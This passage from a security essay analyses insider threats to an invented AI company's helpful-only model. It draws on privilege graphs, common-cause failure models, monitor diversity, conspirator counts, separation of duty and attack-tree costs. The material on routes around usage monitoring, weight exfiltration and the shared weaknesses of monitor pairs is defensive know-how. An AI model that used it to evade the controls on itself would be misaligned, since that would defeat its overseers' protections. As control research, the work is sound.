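A privilege graph of a whole organisation can have millions of arrows, too many to test every combination. Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon worked on such a graph in *Heat-ray* (2009), a study of "identity snowball" attacks, in which someone who controls one machine uses the accounts logged in there to take over other machines, and so on. Their work later inspired BloodHound.

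The researchers collected data from one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 machines at random and calculated how far an attacker could get from each. From 981 of them, the attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

Heat-ray suggests permissions to remove, an administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the program recalculates. It also learns from these decisions which kinds of change the administrator finds practical. One suggestion can cover a group of arrows, such as those from a group of accounts to all the machines it can administer. The number of dangerous starting machines in a sample of 1,000 fell from 981 to 453 after one round of accepted changes, and to 41 after ten rounds.

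Over the ten rounds, Heat-ray made 9,000 suggestions, of which 1,745 met the researchers' criteria for a practical change. Reviewing them took less than three hours in total. The biggest gains came early, when the program found machines that gave administrative rights to groups with thousands of members, and scripts that used powerful accounts to log in to many machines.

Simpler rules did much worse with a similar number of suggestions. One rule ranked groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they could administer. After the researchers removed the administrative rights of 167 groups found this way, just over half of the sampled machines were still dangerous. Combining this rule with another for powerful accounts still left more than 240 dangerous machines. A permission can matter a great deal because of its position in the network, even if neither of the things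 it connects looks unusual.

Heat-ray looks for a "sparsest cut", a small set of arrows whose removal divides the network into two large parts. The researchers chose this over an ordinary minimum cut because they wanted to limit the damage from any starting point instead of protecting one target. Separating a single machine from the rest might take only one change, but it would hardly help with that goal.

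That aim limits what the 96% means for an AI company. The figure measures how many starting points let an attack spread widely. It doesn't show whether anyone faced more controls on the way to a particular system, and an insider who wants the frontier model may need to reach only that system. The figure also comes from recalculating the graph after the accepted changes, so it is evidence about possible paths in one organisation, not about how often attacks succeeded.

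### Choosing repairs on a budget

If a security team doesn't have time to remove enough permissions to close every route, it can at least try to make the remaining routes longer. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) model this as a game in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*. The defender blocks a limited number of arrows, trying to make the shortest remaining path as long as possible on average. The attacker sees which arrows are blocked and takes that path.

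Picking the best repair at each step, known as the greedy method, can go wrong. In one example, three accounts each have an arrow to the same machine. Two arrows lead out of that machine, and both continue to the target along connections that the defender can't block. The defender can block two arrows in total. Blocking just one outgoing arrow achieves nothing because the other still works, so the greedy method blocks two of the three incoming arrows, and one account can still reach the target. Blocking both outgoing arrows would have stopped all three accounts.

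This problem is also hard in general, even when every path is short. But Guo and colleagues noticed that permissions in an Active Directory system tend to follow the organisation chart, which is a tree, with exceptions such as someone in human resources who needs data from marketing's computers. Their algorithms find the best choice efficiently when such exceptions are few or when the graph is close to a tree in certain other ways.

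Guo, Ward and colleagues extended the approach to graphs with tens of thousands of nodes in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2023). They suggest setting the budget to the number of permissions an administrator has time to check and remove. If each takes an hour and the administrator has an eight-hour day, the budget is eight. Because organisations keep their real graphs confidential, the researchers in both papers tested their methods on artificial ones. Their algorithms may be less effective in a company whose permissions have drifted far from its organisation chart.

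Both papers also allow for arrows that the defender can't block because people need them for their work. In the invented company, one such arrow is the red-team researcher's access to the helpful-only model. A program that didn't account for this might suggest taking the researcher off the access list, which would raise the researcher's count to 2 but end the company's safety testing.

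## Testing whether the controls are independent

The control counts in the table are based on the assumption that the company's six controls are independent. If defeating one control also defeats another, a person with a count of two may have only one obstacle left.

Two controls are structurally independent if they share no system, key, operator or code. They are statistically independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The chance that two statistically independent controls both fail is the product of their separate chances, so if each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

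An analyst can check whether controls are structurally independent by reading configurations and asking who operates each control. Statistical independence is harder to establish because it depends on how often the controls fail together. A structural link usually makes failures correlated, but controls without one can still fail together. For example, two reviewers in separate teams may both be rushing before a launch, and each may approve a change they would normally question.

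People often confuse different senses of "independent". Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall early writers on reliable software who described "independent" teams building "independent" versions, in the hope that these would fail "independently". Only independent failure has a formal definition, and having independent teams and versions doesn't guarantee it.

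### Listing what each control relies on

To test whether the controls are independent, the analyst lists everything each control relies on and looks for items that appear more than once. In his reliability lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand treats this as a search for similarities, such as the same design, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures and location.

In the invented company, most of the controls turn out to consult one directory, the identity system's record of accounts and groups:

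| Control | What it looks up in the directory |
|---|---|
| c1: access list | Who may use the helpful-only model |
| c2: second signature | Who may sign a release of weights |
| c3: approval of training jobs | Who may approve a job |
| c4: review of serving configuration | Who may act as the second engineer |
| c5: usage monitoring | Nothing |
| c6: limit on outbound data | Nothing |

The analyst then assumes that a shared item has failed, marks every control that fails with it and redoes the count. Each shared item counts as one thing to defeat, however many controls depend on it.

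Nuclear engineers have long used a similar procedure. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, groups components that are alike, operated under the same procedure, or in the same place. A computer program fails a whole group at once in the fault tree and checks whether the system fails too. If no group causes the system to fail by itself, the manual advises keeping the groups that would do so in combination with some other failure.

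Defeating the directory removes c1 to c4 but doesn't achieve the goal, because every route also includes c5 or c6. An analyst who looked only for single points of failure would wrongly dismiss the directory as harmless.

For an ordinary researcher, the directory adds two ways to reach the goal, {directory, c5} and {directory, c6}. The control count stays at two. The retraining route used to require defeating three controls, but the researcher can now defeat the directory instead of c2 and c3, which reduces the total to two. Sharing shortens a route when several controls on that route share the same item. c1 also shares a directory with c4, but c4 is on another route, so this doesn't shorten {c1, c5}. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms was the dangerous kind of sharing, because the same person would have had to get past both of the safeguards it switched off.

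Some shared items do not matter. In an example from the 1989 manual, staff service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after servicing it. They will probably discover a mistake in servicing the first pump before anyone repeats it on the third. The invented company could similarly update its monitoring and its outbound limit on different days, and test one before changing the other.

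The analyst should also check what each control does when something it relies on is unavailable. If the directory fails and all four controls refuse everyone, the company has an outage, but nobody gets closer to the helpful-only model. If a control instead lets people through whenever it can't reach the directory, an ordinary failure would disable it.

It is hard to know how far down to take the list, because all six controls run on computers that someone administers. If one person has full rights over every machine, including the ones that run the monitoring and the outbound limit, that person's count could be zero. A reasonable place to stop is an item that no single role can change.

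### The identity administrator

The identity administrator can edit the directory, so for this role the shared item is already defeated. Crossing out c1 to c4 leaves very little of each route:

| Route | Controls left on paper | Controls left after the test |
|---|---|---|
| {c1, c5} | 2 | {c5} |
| {c4, c5} | 2 | {c5} |
| {c2, c3, c5} | 3 | {c5} |
| {c2, c6} | 2 | {c6} |

The administrator's control count falls from 2 to 1. The privilege graph had already shown part of the reason, which is that the administrator can edit the access list. Moving the access list out of the directory would leave the count at 1, because the administrator could still change who reviews the serving configuration or who signs a release. An analyst who relied only on the access list finding might recommend that move and expect the count to return to 2.

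The test also rules out one of the company's repair plans. For most roles, the company could close every route by making either {c5, c2} or {c5, c6} unbeatable. But the administrator decides who counts as a signatory, so strengthening c2 won't stop them, and only {c5, c6} works against that role.

To bring the count back to 2, the company could take c1, c2 and c4 out of the directory. c3 could stay, since its route would then still contain c2 and c5. It would probably be cheaper to require someone outside the identity team to approve any change to the four groups. The administrator would then have to defeat this new control as well as c5 or c6. The list of approvers would have to be kept outside the directory, or the administrator could edit that too.

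The controls share more than the directory. The security team operates both c2 and c5, and the chief executive has authority over everyone who operates a control. That authority can make the controls fail together to the extent that the operators would obey.

### Why a third control may add little

A list of dependencies contains only the links that somebody thought to look for. Reliability engineers allow for the others by assuming that a certain share of failures is common to all the controls. The usual method is the beta-factor model, which has three quantities:

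- q is the chance that any one control fails.
- β (beta) is the share of those failures that come from a common cause.
- n is the number of controls.

The chance that all of them fail is then:

P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)ⁿ + βq

In the first term, every control fails separately. In the second, one event defeats them all. Suppose q and β are both 0.1:

| Controls | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
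|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

If the controls were independent, adding a third control would cut the risk to a tenth of what it is with two. With β at 0.1, the third control cuts the risk by about 40%, and a fourth makes almost no difference. The risk cannot fall below βq, which is 0.01 here, however many controls the company adds. A company with three controls would do much better to look for shared causes of failure than to add a fourth control, because halving β would reduce the risk from 0.011 to about 0.006.

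These values are only illustrations. Rausand describes how engineers choose β under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. They answer about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. The score gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that interprets their readings. A value of 0.1 is therefore at the top of the range for physical equipment. Common-cause failures are rare, so there is little data to check such scores against.

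β is even harder to estimate for deliberate attacks. An insider who knows that several controls share the directory may well start there, whereas floods and software bugs aren't aimed at shared parts. A β estimated from accidents is therefore likely to be too low. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability in security because the defender is uncertain about what attackers will do, even when the attackers are not. But they accept that extrapolating from past data works better for mass vandalism than for one-off attacks by hostile governments, where it is close to impossible. An insider's attempt to reach the frontier model is probably more like the one-off attack.

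The model also assumes that a common cause defeats every control or none, but the directory defeats only four of the company's six. The analyst should therefore put known links into the tree and use β only for unknown ones. Rausand also points out that the formula keeps q fixed, so lowering β raises the chance of separate failures, whereas a company that removed a shared cause would expect q to fall too.

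When one control turns out to be weak, the others may share the weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this principle when it assesses how significant a deficiency at a plant is. Analysts raise the failure probability of the affected component and also adjust the probability that the same deficiency affected its backups. In the regulator's experience, the possibility of components failing from a shared cause is often a substantial part of the risk. If the invented company found that its second serving engineer approved changes without reading them, it should check whether the compute team approves training jobs in the same way.

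Sharing a control between routes has the opposite effect on a risk estimate. Suppose each control fails independently half the time, and the only routes are {c1, c5} and {c4, c5}. Each route has a 25% chance of opening, so treating the routes as independent gives a 44% chance that at least one opens. But both routes require c5, the monitoring, to fail. When it does, there is a 75% chance that c1 or c4 has failed too, so the chance that at least one route opens is half of that, or 37.5%. Homer, Ou and Schmidt, in *A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks*, use this kind of reasoning to correct earlier methods that treated overlapping attack paths as independent. They first settle what happened at the shared point, then combine the paths.

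### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A company might try to make its controls statistically independent just by having different people build each one. Software engineers hoped this approach would work in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system accepts the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, the majority of three should almost never be wrong.

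In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

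Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The researchers rejected with great confidence the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

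Programmers working separately had made the same mistakes. Copying seems unlikely, since the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

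About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, a company that tests its controls thoroughly could be left with a few failures, most of them shared between controls.

The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. The researchers concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of the technique's supporters attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it.

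More testing can't always settle whether two controls are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two controls fail together less than once in a million attempts, a company would need about three million attempts without a joint failure. It could perhaps run that many attempts against a filter, but not against a step that requires human approval.

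Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many programs to one specification. An AI company could now afford two separately written monitoring systems. But if the same model wrote both, they might share blind spots, as the students' programs did.

### Choosing controls that fail differently

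Security researchers object that anyone who can defeat one copy of a control can defeat two. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this depends on the threat. Their example is the Internet's root name servers, 13 groups of computers that direct traffic to the right addresses. A fire at one site is unlikely to coincide with fires at the other 12. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces about 13 times the work. But if all the servers run software with the same flaw, attacking all of them takes little extra work. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, having 13 gives the attacker more places to try.

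They distinguish three ways of making controls less alike:

- **Separation** keeps the controls apart, for instance by running them on different machines under different teams.
- **Forced diversity** requires the builders to use different methods, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.
- **Tailored diversity** makes each control strongest where the others are weakest, which requires knowing those weaknesses in some detail.

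At best, separation can give statistical independence, and any remaining common influence on the controls will make them more likely to fail together. Tailored diversity can do better than independence. Littlewood and Strigini express this with an equation for two detection systems, A and B:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the systems' average chances of missing an attack. The covariance measures how much the systems tend to miss the same attacks. It is positive if they share weaknesses, zero if they are independent, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

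Suppose the invented company already has monitor A and wants a second one. Misuse happens equally often in chat and through AI agents, and for misuse of either kind, each monitor's misses are independent of the others':

| Monitor | Misses in chat | Misses through agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| D | 60% | 20% | 40% |

A and B together miss 13% of misuse because both are weak on agents, while A and C together miss only 5%. B and C have the same average, so multiplying the averages would predict a 9% miss rate for either pair. Even D, the worst monitor by itself, would be a better partner for A than B would, since A and D together miss 8%. Choosing the two systems with the best individual scores can therefore be a mistake, as Littlewood and Strigini warn. They recommend measuring how detection systems perform on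 each category of attack, because a single average doesn't show these differences.

An insider may also choose where to operate. Someone who knew the weakness of A and B would use agents, and the pair would miss 25% of that misuse. A and C together would miss 5% of each kind of misuse, so the choice wouldn't help the insider.

A control count can't distinguish these pairs, because a second monitor run by a different team adds one to the red-team researcher's count whether the company buys B or C. The analyst could report the count along with any evidence that the controls have different weaknesses. The intention to make controls different is poor evidence that they are. Littlewood and Strigini criticise one design whose builders claimed that supporting several programming languages and platforms protected the system against common failures. That support shows what the builders tried to do,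 but not how well it worked.

### Counting unknown flaws

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2010) introduced a measure that applies the rule about shared items to zero-day flaws, which are software flaws the defender has no fix for because the defender doesn't know they exist. Nobody can estimate how likely or severe such a flaw is, so the measure, k, is the smallest number of distinct flaws an attacker would need to reach a particular target, assuming that any program on the network might contain one. A higher k is better because an attacker is less likely to have several unknown flaws available at once.

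Because k counts distinct flaws, a flaw that the attacker uses twice counts only once. Suppose an attacker has to break into a web server and then a database behind it. If both computers run the same remote-login program, one flaw in that program could let the attacker into both, so k is 1 even though the attack has two steps. If the only way into the web server is through a different program, k rises to 2. Adding a third computer with the same login program between them would lengthen the attack without changing k.

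Finding k is NP-hard in general, but checking whether it exceeds a small number is practical, as with control counts. The result depends on an accurate inventory of which software runs where. It also assumes that different programs have different flaws, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to be cautious about that assumption. Two login programs from rival companies may contain the same mistake or the same borrowed code.

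The measure can't replace counting controls when the attacker is an insider, because a person with enough authority, such as the security engineer, may not need to exploit a flaw. But the analyst can apply the same rule to the software behind the controls. If the second signature (c2) and the approval of training jobs (c3) run on the same approval software, one flaw could defeat both. The retraining route would then require only two distinct failures, even if the company gave each control its own directory.

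## Counting how many people must act together

In the invented company, the security team operates both the second signature (c2) and the usage monitoring (c5). A researcher who persuades one security engineer to help can get past both, but they still add two to the control count. The analyst therefore also works out each role's helper count, which is the fewest other people who must cooperate before someone in that role can reach the goal.

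As with the control count, the analyst crosses out the controls that the role holds, then looks for the fewest people who could get someone past the rest. For the ordinary researcher, this gives:

| Route | Controls to defeat | Possible helpers | Helpers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c1, c5} | 2 | Safety lead and a security engineer | 2 |
| {c4, c5} | 2 | Second serving engineer and a security engineer | 2 |
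| {c2, c3, c5} | 3 | A security engineer and someone on the compute team | 2 |
| {c2, c6} | 2 | A security engineer and someone on the network team | 2 |

The retraining route has the most controls, but it needs no more helpers than the others.

Suppose the company reorganises and gives the limit on outbound data (c6) to the security team. One security engineer can now both sign the release and lift the limit, so the researcher needs only one helper to copy the weights out. The researcher's control count stays at 2 because nobody has removed a control. A security engineer who wants the model now needs no helper, and that role's control count falls from 1 to 0 because it holds everything on the route.

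A helper can be someone who doesn't operate any control. For example, a red-team researcher already on the access list could replace the safety lead on {c1, c5} by passing on answers from the helpful-only model. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* makes the general point that information can reach someone who never gains the right to access it. The ordinary researcher still needs two helpers, but more people could fill one of those roles.

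The helper count assumes that the researcher needs somebody's cooperation to get past each control. If the researcher can evade the monitoring by technical means, one helper may be enough. A board should see both counts, because a company can have many controls that only a few people operate, or many operators whose controls are easy to evade.

### Conspirators in the take-grant model

The privilege graph shows which powers a person could gain, but it doesn't directly show how many other people would have to act first. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, found an exact way to calculate that number for one kind of system. The model is a network of users and passive items, such as files, connected by arrows labelled with rights. Two of these rights let other rights spread. A user with the "take" right over something can copy any right it has, and a user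 with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user has.

A conspirator is a user who must carry out at least one operation before a particular person gains a particular right. To find the fewest conspirators, the analyst takes three steps:

1. List everything each user can give rights to or take rights from, including through a chain of takes.
2. Link two users if their lists overlap somewhere that a right can pass from one to the other. If both can only leave rights there, or both can only collect them, the overlap is useless.
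3. Find the shortest chain of linked users from someone who can get hold of the right to someone who can deliver it to the person who wants it. That person may be the last link.

Snyder proved that completing the transfer takes at least as many users as there are in this chain, and that this number is always enough.

The UC Davis lecture course *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) works through an example in which user x wants a right that user e holds. The shortest chain has four conspirators, e, c, b and x, so x needs three helpers. User e grants the right to user d, c takes it from d and grants it to b, b leaves it on an item called a, and x takes it from there. The right passes through d's account, but d doesn't have to do anything and so isn't a conspirator.

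Conspirators may also be unwitting. In his definition of theft, Snyder assumes that owners of a right don't grant it to anyone, but he lets them take part in other ways because someone could dupe them. Helpers in the invented company could be duped too. A security engineer who silences an alert after hearing a plausible story about a test counts as a helper, as does a safety lead who helps because they believe the researcher's project needs the helpful-only model. Even with a helper count of two, the researcher could be the only dishonest person involved.

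The shortest chain applies to one right at a time. An analyst could use it to count the people who must act to put the researcher on the access list, but the route {c1, c5} also requires somebody to deal with the monitoring. The analyst has to combine the two groups and count anyone in both only once.

Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, extended the count to the sharing of information and used it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. Snyder had noted that conspirators can make it harder to work backwards like this by deleting rights afterwards to hide what they did.

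### Requiring at least k people

A company can set a rule for how many people it must take to complete a task. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines such a policy by the permissions the task requires and a minimum number of people, k. The company complies if no group of k − 1 people has all of those permissions between them.

The example is a firm that buys goods in four steps: ordering them, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and paying. The firm wants at least three people to take part and nobody to be able to both order and pay. Alice can check deliveries and pay, while Bob can order goods and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, but the two of them can complete all four steps, which breaks the three-person policy.

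The invented company needs one such policy for each of its four routes. It can now truthfully claim that at least two people must act, because no employee holds every control on any route. It can't claim three, because a security engineer and the safety lead can complete {c1, c5} together. A scheme that starts with an ordinary researcher takes three people only because the researcher holds none of the needed controls. After the reorganisation, one person could complete a route alone, so the company could no longer truthfully claim two.

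Li and colleagues proved that checking a policy of this kind is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case, as with finding a smallest hitting set. But the work grows quickly only with k. In a company with 2,000 employees, the analyst can check a two-person policy by checking each employee once. A three-person policy requires checking about 2 million pairs, and a four-person policy about 1.3 billion groups of three. Employees with identical permissions are interchangeable, so the analyst usually has far fewer groups to check.

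Many access systems instead forbid one person from having two particular roles. Software can check these rules quickly because it only has to look at one person at a time. Checking whether the rules achieve their purpose is much harder. Li and colleagues showed that this problem is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, where each rule covers a pair of roles and the aim is only to stop any one person from having every permission.

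A routine reorganisation can also defeat these rules. Suppose the invented company bars anyone from being on both the security team and the network team. When it moves c6 to the security team, everybody still obeys the rule, but each security engineer can now copy the weights out alone. The rule only restricts which roles a person can hold, so it doesn't stop a role from gaining permissions. Li and colleagues warn about this kind of change, and note that no rule about pairs of roles can help if a single role has all the permissions needed.

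Timing causes another failure. In one of their examples, Bob orders goods, loses his permission to order and then gains permission to pay. He never has both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. Similarly, a safety lead who moves to the security team might leave behind access-list entries that he approved. The company could have somebody else review them before he starts the new job.

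Some systems let a person hold two roles but not use both in the same login session. This does little to separate duties, because the person can do half the task in one role, log out, and log back in to finish it in the other.

### Absence and emergency access

Companies also need work to continue when people are ill or on holiday. After Hurricane Katrina, Li, Wang and Tripunitara developed a way to state this requirement in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* (2009). In its simplest form, if any s people are absent, the remaining people must together still have all the permissions needed for a task.

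Resilience to staff absences can conflict with separation of duty. Giving everyone every permission would satisfy any resilience requirement but defeat separation, and giving nobody any permissions would do the reverse. A company with enough staff can meet both requirements. Li and colleagues describe an office where releasing funds takes three permissions. None of its five employees has all three, and the office can still release funds when any two are away. It can't release them when all three people who can endorse a payment are absent.

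They also give a simple construction in which the company assigns each of a task's n permissions to s + 1 people and gives nobody more than one. It then takes n people to complete the task, and the task can still be completed if any s of the permission holders are absent. For the second signature and the outbound limit, tolerating one absence would take 2 × 2 = 4 people.

Adding these people doesn't lower the helper count, but it gives the researcher more people to choose from. One person for each control makes one possible pair of helpers, two people for each make four pairs, and four people for each make 16. The company has to weigh the risk of an interruption against the chance that one of these pairs would agree to help.

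Emergency access lets somebody skip an approval when the usual approver is away, which is cheaper than employing more people. Suppose the security engineer on call can lift the outbound limit if nobody from the network team is available. That engineer can then complete {c2, c6} alone, so the role's control count and helper count both fall from 1 to 0. An ordinary researcher needs only one helper. This has the same effect as the reorganisation, but it may not appear on any organisation chart.

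If the engineer on call also decides what qualifies as an emergency, the count is always 0. The company can restore it to 1 by requiring someone outside the security team to declare the emergency. It could also hire a second network administrator and remove the emergency power. An analyst should calculate the counts with emergency access switched on, then find out who can switch it on.

### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

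Nuclear organisations have detailed working rules that require at least two people. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. An AI company would want much the same protection for its helpful-only model.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), units identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both members of a team must have passed a reliability programme and completed safety training. They must also know the task's safety and security requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly.

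The last requirement is the most useful one for the invented company. A security engineer who signs every release without understanding it would satisfy a two-signature rule but would not qualify for an Air Force team. The company's rule is also narrower, since c2 requires a second person only when the weights leave storage, and not while a red-team researcher uses the helpful-only model.

The instruction allows people to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon. It specifies that war plan exercises are not emergencies. An AI company could be just as specific, for example by ruling out a product launch as a reason for emergency access.

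A two-person rule sets k at 2, so it can fail if both people cooperate. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2020 guidance, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, defines collusion as cooperation for an illegal or malicious purpose with another insider or with an outsider. It covers evaluating measures against collusion separately from evaluating protective measures in general. An outsider holds none of the company's controls, so colluding with one doesn't reduce the number of insiders needed, although the outsider may bring money or skill.

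Some nuclear rules also limit who can be on a team. A Department of Defense directive bars people with the Energy Department's Sigma 14 access from any two-person team that could give access to a nuclear weapon. Like the rules that Li, Tripunitara and Bizri studied, this one makes certain roles incompatible, but it applies across two organisations.

### When the chief executive gives the order

The chief executive's control count is 2 on paper, but the people who operate the controls may obey an order to let the chief executive past. If they would, the analyst should treat their controls as ones that the role already holds:

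| Who obeys | Controls the chief executive gains | Control count |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 2 |
| Safety lead only | c1 | 1 |
| Security team only | c2, c5 | 1 |
| Safety lead and security team | c1, c2, c5 | 0 |
| Everyone except the security team | c1, c3, c4, c6 | 1 |

When the safety lead and the security team both obey the chief executive, the route {c1, c5} is open and the count falls from 2 to 0. Two people still have to act, so Snyder's method would count them as conspirators. But the chief executive doesn't have to bribe or deceive either of them, and they may think the order is legitimate.

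Only the security team can keep the count above 0 by refusing on its own, because every route includes either c2 or c5. If the safety lead alone refuses, the chief executive can have the serving configuration changed instead. But all six security engineers must refuse, because each can act alone. If five refuse, the chief executive can ask the sixth.

An approver could refuse without risking their job if they were outside the chief executive's reporting line, for example if the board hired them and only the board could dismiss them. But the chief executive might get around the approver by ordering an engineer to remove the approval step from the software, so the people who maintain that step also need protection.

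The company could deal with this weakness more directly by having another organisation hold something the system needs before it can act, such as part of a cryptographic key. That organisation could stop the system from acting even if every employee obeyed the chief executive, provided the company had no unprotected copy of the weights and no other way to issue a key. The company would depend on that organisation being available, so it might want two outside key-holders, either of whom could approve a request, but the chief executive would then need to persuade only one of them.

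If the company places only the second signature outside the chief executive's command, the chief executive can still use the helpful-only model on the company's machines and order the security team to ignore the alerts. To keep the count at 1 when every employee obeys, the company must place every control in a hitting set outside that command. The smallest hitting sets are still {c2, c5} and {c5, c6}.

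The evidence for either safeguard is mostly indirect. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri quote Roger Needham's 1973 observation that with two keys "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what they protect. This is a good argument for an outside key-holder, but not a test of one. The Sigma 14 rule offers weaker support for an outside approver. It shows that a government thought it worthwhile to keep certain people off a team, but not that an independent approver would refuse a powerful person's request.

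Nuclear two-person rules offer only limited support here because they serve a different purpose. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. The system is meant to stop a subordinate acting alone, but also to carry out the President's order. An AI company that copied it faithfully would be better protected against its engineers, but its chief executive could still have a control count of 0.

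## Putting effort and probability on the routes

The control count and the helper count treat all controls as equally hard to get past. Suppose the invented company's security staff also estimate how many days of skilled work each control would cost someone who doesn't hold it, including any time spent winning over the people who operate it:

| Control | Estimated effort in days |
|---|---|
| c1: access list | 10 |
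| c2: second signature | 20 |
| c3: approval of training jobs | 5 |
| c4: review of serving configuration | 4 |
| c5: usage monitoring | 6 |
| c6: limit on outbound data | 15 |

An ordinary researcher has a control count of 2, and the route that takes the least effort is {c4, c5}, at 10 days. The signing engineer already holds c2, so only c6 remains on the copying route and the count is 1. But passing c6 takes 15 days, so {c4, c5} is also the signing engineer's least-effort route. Both roles face the same minimum effort despite their different counts, because the two weak controls together take less effort to pass than the one strong control.

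### Carrying values up the tree

To find the cheapest route without listing them all, the analyst gives each leaf of the attack tree a value and works upwards. The rule at each join depends on what the value measures:

| Value | At an OR | At an AND | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Take the smallest | Add | The attacker knows the costs and picks the cheapest branch, and work on one step doesn't help with another |
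| Probability, if the attacker tries one branch | Take the largest | Multiply | The attacker picks the likeliest branch, and steps succeed or fail independently |
| Probability, if the attacker tries every branch | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | Multiply | Steps are independent, and one failure doesn't end the attempt |

In the company's tree, a person can get a version without refusals or filters by defeating c1 (10 days), c4 (4 days) or both c2 and c3 (25 days). The value of an OR node is that of its easiest branch, which here is 4 days. Adding 6 days for the monitoring gives 10 days for the route on the company's machines. Copying the weights out takes 20 + 15 = 35 days, so the value at the top of the tree is the smaller of the two, 10 days.

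The two probability rules give different results. If two branches each have a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries one has a 30% chance of succeeding, while one who can try both has a 51% chance. An insider may not get a second try, because a failed attempt can lead to dismissal.

Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, include the risk of punishment. They assume that attackers want to make money and attack only if they expect a profit:

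expected profit = −cost + p × (gain − average penalty after success) − (1 − p) × (average penalty after failure)

Here p is the chance of success, and an average penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. In their example, an attack costs $14,000, has a 10% chance of success and would gain $150,000. The average penalties are $2,000 after success and $1,000 after failure. The expected profit is −$100, so they conclude that a rational attacker would not attack. But with a 10.1% chance of success, the expected profit would be +$49, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.

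Combining several values also makes the OR rule less reliable. Buldas and colleagues keep only the branch with the higher expected profit, calculated as if completing that branch alone earned the full gain. Suppose the gain is 100 and there are no penalties. Branch A costs 10 and works half the time, while branch B costs 2 and works 40% of the time. A's expected profit is 40 and B's is 38, so the rule discards B. But if the attack also needs a second step that costs nothing and works only 20% of the time, the expected profit is 0 with A and 6 with B, so the rule has discarded the better branch.

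The model suits an engineer who might sell access better than it suits a chief executive who wants political power. Buldas and colleagues accept that some motives, such as terrorism, don't fit it well.

### Counting the same control twice

Suppose an insider wants to use the helpful-only model, which requires defeating {c1, c5}, and also to retrain it, which requires defeating {c5, c3}. If each control takes 1 unit of effort to defeat, adding the two totals gives 2 + 2 = 4. But if defeating the monitoring (c5) once is enough for both, the insider has to defeat only c1, c3 and c5, which takes 3 units. Addition counts c5 twice, for the same reason that items repeat in Mauw and Oostdijk's multisets.

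Calculating costs from the bottom of the tree upwards can also hide the best route. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) gives an example in which the goal has two parts. Either a or b is enough for the first part, and either b or c for the second. The costs are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. An analyst working upwards picks b for each part and gets 2 + 2 = 4. The correct answer is 2, because doing b once achieves both parts.

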